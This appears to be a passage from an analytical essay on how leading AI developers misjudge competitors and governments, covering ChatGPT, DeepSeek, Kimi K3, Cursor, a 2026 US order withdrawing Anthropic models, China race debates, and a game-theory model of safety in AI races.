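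The parties to the lawsuit also chose much of what the public has seen. OpenAI published the "0%" email. According to Fortune (2024), its founders complained that Musk had told them they would fail and then sued them when they made progress. They therefore had a reason to release the messages in which he predicted failure. OpenAI later accused Musk of cherry-picking entries from Brockman's private journal. Neither side had much reason to publish dull messages in which the founders judged Google correctly.

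The emails also show how concern about rivals can shape a public statement. In November 2015, OpenAI's founders were deciding how much funding to announce. Musk told them to go well above $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He suggested $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. The commitment may have been genuine, but a Google executive who used the announcement to estimate OpenAI's budget would have been relying on a number that Musk chose partly to impress rivals.

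Memos to all staff are only partly private. OpenAI had 3,200 employees in December 2025, and both Altman's and Dresser's memos reached reporters within days. Anyone who writes to that many people should expect rivals and investors to read it. Dresser also had to motivate a sales force that competed with Anthropic every day. Her memo is good evidence of what OpenAI wanted its staff to think, but her accounting claim deserves weight mainly because Anthropic's filing later confirmed it.

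Sworn testimony is somewhat stronger evidence because lying under oath is a crime, although witnesses still choose what to emphasise. Musk testified in April 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent in AI in 2015, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). His December 2015 email to OpenAI's first employees supports this. In it, he described them as "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", but also said that he liked the odds.

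Public posts and interviews are the weakest evidence of belief, since the speaker may be trying to raise money, recruit researchers or influence a government. They are more persuasive when they go against the speaker's interest. Musk's admission in July praised a competitor, but he also had reason to reassure Anthropic, which was by then a very large customer renting SpaceX's data centres. He was replying to someone who said he could "kill" Anthropic if he wanted to. His testimony in April suggests that the praise was sincere, because he ranked Anthropic first before the companies signed the contract in May, although they may already have been negotiating.

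A self-interested statement can still be correct. Amodei had a strong motive to tell a magazine that Anthropic might overtake OpenAI, and by the usual figures it did. A speaker's motive matters a great deal in judging what they believed, but much less in judging whether the claim was true, because other evidence can often settle that.

Sometimes no such evidence is available. Katz (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* that in November 2026, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Altman said he did not know whether the company's approach to developing AI was safe. He may have been sincerely worried or may have wanted to make investors hesitate. Taken literally, the remark is almost certainly true, because Altman cannot inspect Anthropic's unreleased models, and Amodei could say the same about OpenAI.

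## Which newcomers did the leading developers fail to see coming?

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and SpaceX have often misjudged one another, but each now knows that it competes with the others. Some of the industry's biggest shocks have come from organisations that a leading developer was not treating as competitors.

A developer can miss a newcomer because nobody there looked at evidence that was already public. It can also know the organisation well but put it in a different category from its rivals, as the Hawick directors did with Italian knitwear makers. Sometimes the evidence did not exist yet, and "blind spot" is probably the wrong term for those cases.

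### Google and ChatGPT

Google knew OpenAI well in 2022. The two had competed for researchers for years, and OpenAI had built its GPT models on the transformer, a design Google researchers invented. Google also had its own chatbot, LaMDA, which it had not released to the public.

Google's managers thought chatbots were not good enough. Business Insider reports that Zoubin Ghahramani, who led Google Brain, told the *New York Times* before ChatGPT came out that chatbots were "not something that people can use reliably on a daily basis". At a staff meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it had had LaMDA for a while. Jeff Dean, head of Google AI, replied that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, according to Entrepreneur, which cites CNBC. Later that month, SiliconANGLE's *Report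 says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) described Google as massively expanding its chatbot work because it feared for its search business.

Google seems mainly to have miscategorized chatbots and OpenAI. It appears to have judged chatbots by the standard of a search engine, where a wrong answer is a failure, but many people used ChatGPT to draft letters or write code and could put up with some errors. Google saw OpenAI as a research laboratory and a competitor for staff, and neither view would have led anyone to ask how OpenAI might affect search.

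Nobody knew how popular a chatbot would be, and OpenAI's leaders had argued over whether to release one. Even after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI expected revenue of only about $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024, according to a Reuters report cited in ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*. Google's search advertising brought in about $162 billion in 2022, so a Google executive who had read that forecast would have seen a company expecting to earn less than 1 per cent of that amount by 2024.

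But Google was partly responsible for its own lack of information. It kept LaMDA in-house because it believed people could not rely on a chatbot, so it never found out what the public would do with one. This is another example of enactment, though here the company held a product back instead of selling it.

Some people at Google did see the opportunity. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had built the chatbot that became LaMDA, left in 2021 after Google declined to release it, and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. They had watched people talk to the chatbot, and they probably learned more about demand from that than from its error rate.

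Dean had reason to be cautious. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard contained a factual mistake about a telescope, and Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google had failed to foresee a very large new product, but it may then have overestimated how quickly ChatGPT would hurt its search business. Google's search revenue kept growing, to about $198 billion in 2024.

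### DeepSeek, January 2025

American executives had been confident about their lead. In June 2023, an investor in Delhi asked Sam Altman whether a small team with $10 million could build something substantial. Altman said it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI on training large general-purpose models, but added that it was their job to try anyway. In May 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, put the United States two or three years ahead of China. By December he was saying that China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months.

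On 26 December 2024, DeepSeek published a model called V3 and a technical report that put the cost of its final training run at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report stated that this figure left out earlier research and experiments. Investors took little notice. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and its app soon reached the top of Apple's American download chart. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell about 17 per cent, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in value, more than any company had ever lost in one day.

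Investors overlooked the cost figure for a month after it became public, and they also seem to have misread it. The cost of one training run is a poor measure of what a company spent on chips, staff and failed experiments. DeepSeek's parent hedge fund had bought thousands of Nvidia chips years earlier, so DeepSeek was never the $10 million team that Altman had dismissed.

Dario Amodei replied within days in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which argued that V3's cost was roughly on trend. His reasoning went like this:

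- The cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling by a factor of about four a year.
- Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote the essay, so an equally good model should by then have cost three or four times less.
- V3 was somewhat worse than the American models, by an amount he valued at another factor of two.

Multiplying these gives a factor of up to eight. Only Anthropic knows exactly what Sonnet cost, so outsiders can't complete the calculation, but Amodei put it at a few tens of millions of dollars. If it cost $40 million, an eighth is $5 million, and V3 was almost exactly on trend. If it cost $80 million, an eighth is $10 million, and DeepSeek did considerably better than the trend.

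Amodei also had a reason to play down DeepSeek, because his essay defended the chip export controls that DeepSeek's success seemed to discredit. But he was right that investors had overreacted. In July 2025, Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

### Were the laboratories surprised too?

Amodei wrote that V3 was the real innovation and that Anthropic had noticed it when it came out. He wrote this in hindsight, but there is better evidence from 2024, when Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, was discussing DeepSeek's models in his newsletter *Import AI*. DeepSeek's Chinese competitors had noticed the company even earlier, because its low prices set off a price war among them in May 2024. Many investors seem to have found out about DeepSeek from an app chart, whereas people at these companies were reading technical papers and price lists.

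DeepSeek largely surprised the press and the stock market, but it surprised some laboratories too. The Information reported that Meta had set up four teams to study how DeepSeek had built its model. Meta had the most to explain, since it gave away its own Llama models and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just given away a better one.

Altman's reaction is harder to interpret. On the day of the crash, he called R1 impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but he had said before R1 appeared that it would arrive in a couple of weeks, so his promise is poor evidence that OpenAI changed its schedule. On the day of the o3-mini release, he told Reddit users that OpenAI would keep "less of a lead" than in previous years, and that he thought it had been on the wrong side of history about open models. An executive gains little by telling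 customers that his lead is shrinking, so he probably believed it. OpenAI published two open-weight models that August.

### Kimi K3, July 2026

Eighteen months later, another Chinese company, Moonshot, caused similar alarm when it unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. Moonshot called K3 the world's largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters and performance approaching that of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called it a "shock debut" that had rattled Silicon Valley, partly because K3 cost so much less.

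Commentators interpreted the news about Kimi K3 to fit what they already thought. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, warned about American regulation, the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, questioned a trillion dollars of American spending. *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) reports that K3 also revived investors' doubts about that spending, though analysts still expected demand for computing to rise.

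The laboratories had very likely heard of Moonshot, which had been publishing strong models for some time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Anyone who followed that figure would have expected an open-weight model about as good as K3 within a few months. In April, Elon Musk had ranked the Chinese open-source models above his own company's, although SpaceX's prospectus named none of their makers.

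A developer can know about a company without treating it mainly as a competitor. Anthropic's statement on open-weight models, published ten days after K3's debut, is an example. Amodei discusses Chinese laboratories there mainly as a danger to national security. He attributes part of their progress to *distillation* (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), which he says can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier. In his 2025 essay, he had put DeepSeek seven to ten months behind. He mentions competition for customers mostly when denying that he wants protection from it.

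That heading may be right for Amodei's purposes, but a company that loses a customer to Kimi loses the revenue regardless of what the Chinese government intends. A manager who reads about Moonshot only in security briefings may also not learn its prices.

OpenAI's public position was unsettled. Greg Brockman, its president, called K3 "pretty good" and said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). The same day, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. A few days later, OpenAI and Google, which had at first abstained, signed an industry letter urging Washington not to restrict such models. Anthropic did not sign. A company can believe a technology is risky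 and still oppose restricting it, but OpenAI might have decided on its position sooner if it had planned for K3.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, argues that people did not use R1 for economically valuable work, but that K3 can do such work. If so, R1 was less of a commercial threat than K3, although it was the more famous shock.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

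Moonshot released an improved version, K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. It costs half as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all on 53. Only Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. No open-weight model had come so close to the top, although Moonshot did not publish K3.1 Pro's weights until 4 November.

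Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured in days how far open-weight models trailed closed ones. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from the public release of its weights back to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score. He used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which allows comparison over several years.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when its weights came out |
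|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

R1 caused by far the biggest panic, yet it was further behind the frontier than Llama 3.1, which had caused no panic on the stock market. Price and the developer's nationality probably explain the alarm better than closeness to the frontier, which does not explain it very well. Amodei wrote in his 2025 essay that the real novelty was that a Chinese company had been first to demonstrate the expected fall in costs.

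K3.1 Pro could rank second at launch and still be about two months behind, because the lag depends on when another model first reached the same score, not on how many models have since beaten that score. The lag also grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, with a score of 337 against 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2.

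The lag on release day therefore understates how far behind open-weight models usually are. Suppose a laboratory publishes a new open-weight model every 100 days, each one 64 days behind when it appears, and nobody else publishes a better one in between. The best open-weight model would then be between 64 and 164 days behind, or 114 on average. That is close to Epoch's figure of four months, though Epoch uses a different index.

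Raschka adds that the closed labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. An Anthropic executive may therefore see a wider gap than a customer does and be slower to worry about losing business.

### Cursor, a customer that became a rival

Cursor is a program for writing software, made by the San Francisco company Anysphere. It was a customer of both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it offered to programmers. Then both companies began selling coding tools to the same programmers. Cursor reportedly estimated that a subscriber paying $200 a month for Claude Code, Anthropic's tool, could use about $5,000 worth of computing. Cursor could hardly match that price while paying Anthropic for the same models.

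In March 2026, Cursor released its own coding model, Composer 2, at a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, between Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 63.9. A company's own benchmark tends to favor its product, but Cursor published these results even though they placed its model below OpenAI's.

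Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, but admitted this only after Moonshot employees examined the model. An employee said that about a quarter of the pretraining came from Kimi and that Cursor had done the rest.

SpaceX quickly saw the value of this. In April, it announced that it had the right to either buy Cursor or pay $10 billion to work with it, and in June it decided to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to WPLG's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). Cursor (2026) announced in August that the purchase was complete, and described the new Grok 4.6 as an early look at what the two could build together. SpaceX now owned a coding product that had begun with a Chinese model, so somebody there presumably knew how good Kimi was, regardless of what the prospectus listed.

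The evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI failed to see Cursor coming is weaker than the evidence that Google failed to see ChatGPT coming. Both companies supplied Cursor and could see how much it bought, so they would have noticed if it started buying less. OpenAI's start-up fund had backed Cursor in 2023, and CNBC reported in 2025 that OpenAI had approached Cursor's developer, Anysphere, about buying the company. Anthropic agreed to rent SpaceX's data centres in May 2026, a month after SpaceX announced its right to buy Cursor, so Anthropic knew that SpaceX might soon own a competitor to Claude Code.

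The leading developers may have underestimated how little a customer needed to build to compete with them. Cursor had more than a million programmers using its product daily, Moonshot had already done the expensive early training, and SpaceX then supplied the chips. A manager who checked each of the three companies separately for a product like Claude Code would have found no serious threat until Composer 2 came out.

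Suppliers can become rivals, just as customers can. On 1 December 2026, Amazon, one of Anthropic's main suppliers of computing, published the weights of Ergo, which became the leading American open-weight model. Ergo is 175 days behind, so it is unlikely to take many customers from Claude soon, but Amazon already has the chips and the business customers that Cursor and Moonshot each lacked.

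## How do AI developers picture governments and foreign state programmes?

The newcomers that surprised the leading developers were all companies, but governments affect developers too, sometimes more abruptly than a competitor can. In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models from every customer, three days after launching one of them.

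Lists of competitors can easily omit governments because they cover sellers. SpaceX names only companies in the competition section of its prospectus. Thatchenkery and Katila recorded which firms named which other firms, so a state could not have appeared in their data even if managers worried about it. Even when Bergen and Peteraf search for potential competitors, they look for organisations that might one day serve the same customers. That search could miss a government, which can take a product off the market without selling anything.

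Developers write about governments mostly in essays and policy submissions. In these, a foreign state can appear as a rival that might build powerful AI first, or as a thief of models and research. A developer's own government can appear as a customer, a regulator that delays a release, or a protector that keeps advanced chips away from foreign laboratories.

One government can have several of these roles at once. American military planners reportedly used an old version of Claude for operations against Iran, according to Graylin's Asia Society analysis, *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Yet the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March 2026, as Arab News reported in *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026).

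How executives see a country also depends on what their company sells. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei saying that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls, but saw an opportunity to spread American technology abroad. A Chinese laboratory with more chips is a stronger rival for Amodei, but it may also be a customer for Su.

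### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta describe China

In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way in China and that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The New Yorker reported this, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The published emails between OpenAI's founders suggest that his colleagues feared Google more than China.

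OpenAI still made the argument in 2025. Transformer reports that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, including in every proposal. It cited competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, increase government use of AI, and loosen copyright limits on training data.

These mentions are weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believe. The administration had made beating China its goal, so anyone who wanted something from it had reason to use the same language. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

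Amodei proposed a more detailed plan in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. An "entente" of allied democracies would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share in AI's economic benefits, or face a superior military equipped with AI. His 2025 remark about chips fits this plan, as does his July 2026 statement on open-weight models, in which he treated Chinese laboratories mainly as a security danger.

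Anthropic also describes Chinese companies as thieves. According to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), it documented what it called industrial-scale distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, involving more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The three companies compete with one another, and the figures alone do not show that a government directed any of them.

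In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), Mark Zuckerberg wrote that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, so even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". He argued that any policy that delayed American releases by a month could let foreign models race ahead. He wanted to keep export controls on chips, but opposed restricting foreign open-source models and defended distillation, which Amodei blames for part of China's progress.

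Zuckerberg's view of his own government is just as mixed. He warned that giving government too much power could lead to a totalitarian state, and promised private AI agents whose data even Meta could not hand over. But he proposed that laboratories give officials early access to unfinished models and provide engineers to help secure critical systems. He preferred this to a fixed review period before each release.

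All three companies present China as a rival, but they propose different remedies, each suited to the company's own business. Anthropic sells access to closed models and wants to slow the laboratories that undercut it. Meta publishes open-source models and would lose from limits on them. OpenAI wanted easier access to training data. Their fears may still be sincere and correct, but the proposals are weak evidence of how each company ranks China against its American competitors.

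### What Chinese officials and developers say they want

China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI, but only to say that the country will "explore development paths" for it. The country's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. An official who thinks AI is like electricity would probably care more about how many factories use it than about which laboratory reaches a threshold first.

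Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, similarly wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that there were no signs of a major Manhattan Project-type investment in it. Some of the Chinese government's conduct supports this view. In spring 2026, Chinese companies still needed its approval to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, even after Washington had allowed the sale, and Graylin reports that apparently none had been sold. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would have had a strong reason to let its laboratories buy them, although it might also have wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers.

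Chinese developers have more ambitious goals than those in their government's documents. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but they have much less money for it than American developers. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from several funding rounds and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt the American approach of training ever larger language models. Zhu Songchun, who leads a government-backed AGI institute in Beijing, thinks AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

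Low spending is ambiguous evidence of what these companies want, because they might spend far more if they could. Kwan Yee Ng of the consultancy Concordia AI told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's conclusion that "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI" therefore fits the government better than the companies. American executives who warn of a race often treat DeepSeek and the Chinese state as one actor, and critics who deny there is a race can make the same mistake. Graylin describes a crowded market in which Chinese laboratories compete to survive and publish open models for their own commercial reasons, Alibaba to sell cloud services and DeepSeek to attract researchers. He adds that the state can still direct these companies when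 it thinks important national interests are at stake, and that it has recently pushed some of them to adapt their models to Chinese chips.

### Is there a race between the two countries?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the United States and China are investing so heavily in AI because it could greatly increase a state's power. Altman and Amodei have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*. In 2024, a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

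This case does not require Chinese leaders to want AGI today. They could change their minds within weeks, for example after an American breakthrough, but data centres and power stations take years to build. Someone who thinks the stakes are high enough may want a lead as insurance.

Ó hÉigeartaigh made the best-known argument on the other side in a 2025 paper on the rhetoric and reality of the race. He called the US-China race largely a fiction because "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He wrote that the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that China does not yet appear determined to race, but warn that it could feel compelled to if Americans keep insisting on a race (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). By contrast,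 the historian Niall Ferguson sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers (Ferguson, 2026).

The critics' sources overlap, so their readings of Chinese policy are not independent findings. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the 2025 paper and co-wrote both the Wire China article and the research behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues quote him. However, Transformer's main funder also financed two of the think tanks that pushed for chip controls on China, so the article does not simply repeat its funder's position.

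Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, argue that AI has no finish line and that knowledge about it leaks too quickly for a lead to last. Their argument would hold even if Chinese leaders were racing. OpenAI kept its methods private when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technologies leak slowly. A few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines for decades, but those leads rest on factories and manufacturing skill that a competitor cannot download.

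Zuckerberg also observes that copying keeps leads short, but he thinks this makes every month of a lead precious. Arbel and Tokson agree that a lead is worth having, but think a short one is a poor reason to give up ordinary regulation.

Which of them is right depends largely on how fast AI improves. Suppose a single number could measure capability, and a country is four months behind the leader. If the leader's capability doubles every year, the follower has about 79 per cent of it. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every two months, the same delay leaves the follower with 25 per cent. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improving AI would produce lasting exponential growth, because they expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity. Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's registration statement suggests that the company expects such growth, or at least can't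 safely rule it out.

Graylin also denies that there is a finish line, and uses a game called the stag hunt to describe the situation. Two hunters who cooperate can catch a stag that feeds each of them for a month. Either can catch hares alone and eat for a week, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. In weeks of food, with the United States first, the payoffs are:

| | China hunts the stag | China hunts hares |
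|---|---|---|
| United States hunts the stag | 4, 4 | 0, 1 |
| United States hunts hares | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Hunting the stag is a better choice than hunting hares only if the other hunter is more than 25% likely to join in. Graylin thinks the United States is pursuing the stag, superintelligence, alone, while China collects the hares, the more certain rewards of using ordinary AI. He recommends that both countries start with ordinary AI and pursue superintelligence together later.

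The zero in that cell is disputed. Anyone who believes that one country could build superintelligence alone and keep the advantage would replace it with a number much larger than four, which would make hunting alone look sensible. Rendall and colleagues would replace it with a large negative number, because they think whoever rushes to superintelligence may lose control of it. The stag hunt sets out this disagreement clearly but cannot settle it.

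There is strong evidence that American and Chinese companies compete for customers, with Kimi K3 as one example, but only thin evidence that the Chinese government is trying to reach AGI first. It is unclear whether a lead would last, and people who expect AI progress to speed up sharply have more reason to fear being second.

### The order that took Fable 5 off the market

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that provided for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models and ruled out mandatory licensing. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models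 for all customers.

Officials worried that a reported jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, could give unapproved users access to Fable's hacking abilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The jailbreak report apparently came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, supplies it and competes with it. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Anthropic announced it would begin restoring access the next day (Willison, 2026).

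OpenAI soon faced similar pressure. On 26 June, it confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group that the government had vetted. It said it did not believe this kind of process should become "the long-term default", according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). In early August, the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

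### Had Anthropic seen the order coming?

Under the test proposed earlier, the order exposed a blind spot only if Anthropic had enough information to see a substantial chance of such an order but did not allow for one.

Anthropic had some warning. Transformer reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a risk. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), an analyst recalled arguing, when Trump signed the executive order, that it really created an involuntary licensing system. Anthropic had itself argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, so the idea cannot have been new to it.

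The legal method was much harder to predict. Before the directive, a writer in Just Security had argued that courts would immediately block any attempt to impose a permit system without authority from Congress. Export law looked like an unlikely substitute. According to an essay on a Harvard Law Review blog, a Biden administration rule would have created an export category for model weights, but Trump's officials had rescinded it in May 2025. A lawyer at Anthropic could reasonably have advised that officials were angry but had few ways to act on it.

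Anthropic's response suggests that it had no quick way to exclude only foreign users. But checking every user's nationality is difficult, and preparing for such an order could have looked like a waste of money a month earlier. Anthropic has not published what it expected, but its managers most likely knew that officials objected and underestimated what they would do after the launch. If so, the mistake resembles the neglect of rivals' reactions that Zajac and Bazerman described, with a government in place of a competitor.

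OpenAI had the advantage of seeing what happened to Anthropic, and it negotiated before its release. Zuckerberg proposed early government access two months after the order, so his proposal is better evidence that Meta learned from the episode than that Meta foresaw it.

### The NSA's request on cryptography

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American intelligence agency that makes and breaks codes. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's AI testing centre in 2026 that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The administration asked the laboratories to pause this work, but it is unclear whether all of them did.

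A New York Times report adds that the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team working closely with the agency, according to the summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and neither the NSA nor the two companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request when Faisal wrote on 4 December. The next day, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but that these posed no immediate threat.

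The laboratories probably expected some reaction, because they took the news to the government themselves, but they seem to have misjudged the timing. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued a public warning about encryption sooner than the companies had anticipated. The agency was concerned partly because China might steal the research. Officials and developers both saw China as a potential thief, but the officials also saw the developers as the ones it might steal from.

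According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If that is right, American officials can compare laboratories' unreleased work, which no laboratory can do. It also makes it harder for developers to judge their rivals. A competitor's model may be late because of a technical failure or because the government privately asked for a delay, and a developer that always assumes failure will overestimate its own lead.

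### What is not known about secret programmes

No public evidence establishes whether China, or any other state, has a secret programme to build AGI, or how advanced such a programme might be. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no signs of a Manhattan-type project, and Rendall and colleagues observed that AI lacks the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, but both relied on public sources. Their observations count against a large, visible national effort, but are much weaker evidence against a programme that officials have tried to hide. The lack of evidence is also no reason to believe that a hidden programme exists.

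Graylin concedes that American policymakers may have intelligence that is not public. But he writes that neither government had any significant idea of DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025, although DeepSeek was publishing its work. He gives no source for this claim, and outsiders cannot check it. Secret assessments can also overestimate a rival's progress. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, a 2025 paper on how a government might run such a project, notes evidence that Western observers have historically overestimated Chinese AI progress.

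The record of theft is incomplete too. Arbel and Tokson mention at least one breach in which intruders took proprietary data from a major AI company, and say that others may have gone undetected. The American government also keeps much of its own role secret, including the text of its review framework and the names of the models it has held back. A developer can plan for several possibilities, but it cannot estimate from public information how far ahead or behind a secret state programme is.

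## What does a mistaken belief about a rival do to a race?

A developer that cannot see a rival's unreleased work has to guess how close the rival is, and that guess may affect how careful the developer is. Game theorists have modeled this choice. Their models let us change one belief, hold everything else fixed, and see how the risk changes, but they are not evidence of how executives behave.

### Racing to the precipice

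*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

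A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, so the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
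- It can overtake. To make up the gap it has to choose a safety level just under *s* − *D*, so it can expect about *s* − *D*.

The follower overtakes if *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken, so it chooses

*s* = *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1.

A leader therefore takes more care when its lead is longer and when the teams are less hostile.

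### When the leader is wrong about its lead

Armstrong and colleagues did not study teams with false beliefs, so the figures below are calculations from their model. Let *e* be 0.8 and the true lead 0.4. A leader that knows its true lead chooses *s* = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent.

Now suppose the leader thinks it is only 0.2 ahead. It chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. It still wins, since the follower could not catch it even by taking no precautions, but it has given up half its safety unnecessarily and the risk has risen to 75 per cent.

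A leader that thinks it is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.75. If the follower knows the true gap is 0.4 and can see the leader's safety level, it can win with a level just under 0.75 − 0.4 = 0.35. Winning this way is worth about 0.35 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. So the follower overtakes, and the risk is about 65 per cent.

If both teams believe that the lead is 0.6, the follower sees nothing to gain from overtaking. If it stays back, the leader wins at 0.75 and the risk falls to 25 per cent, half the risk when both teams knew the true lead.

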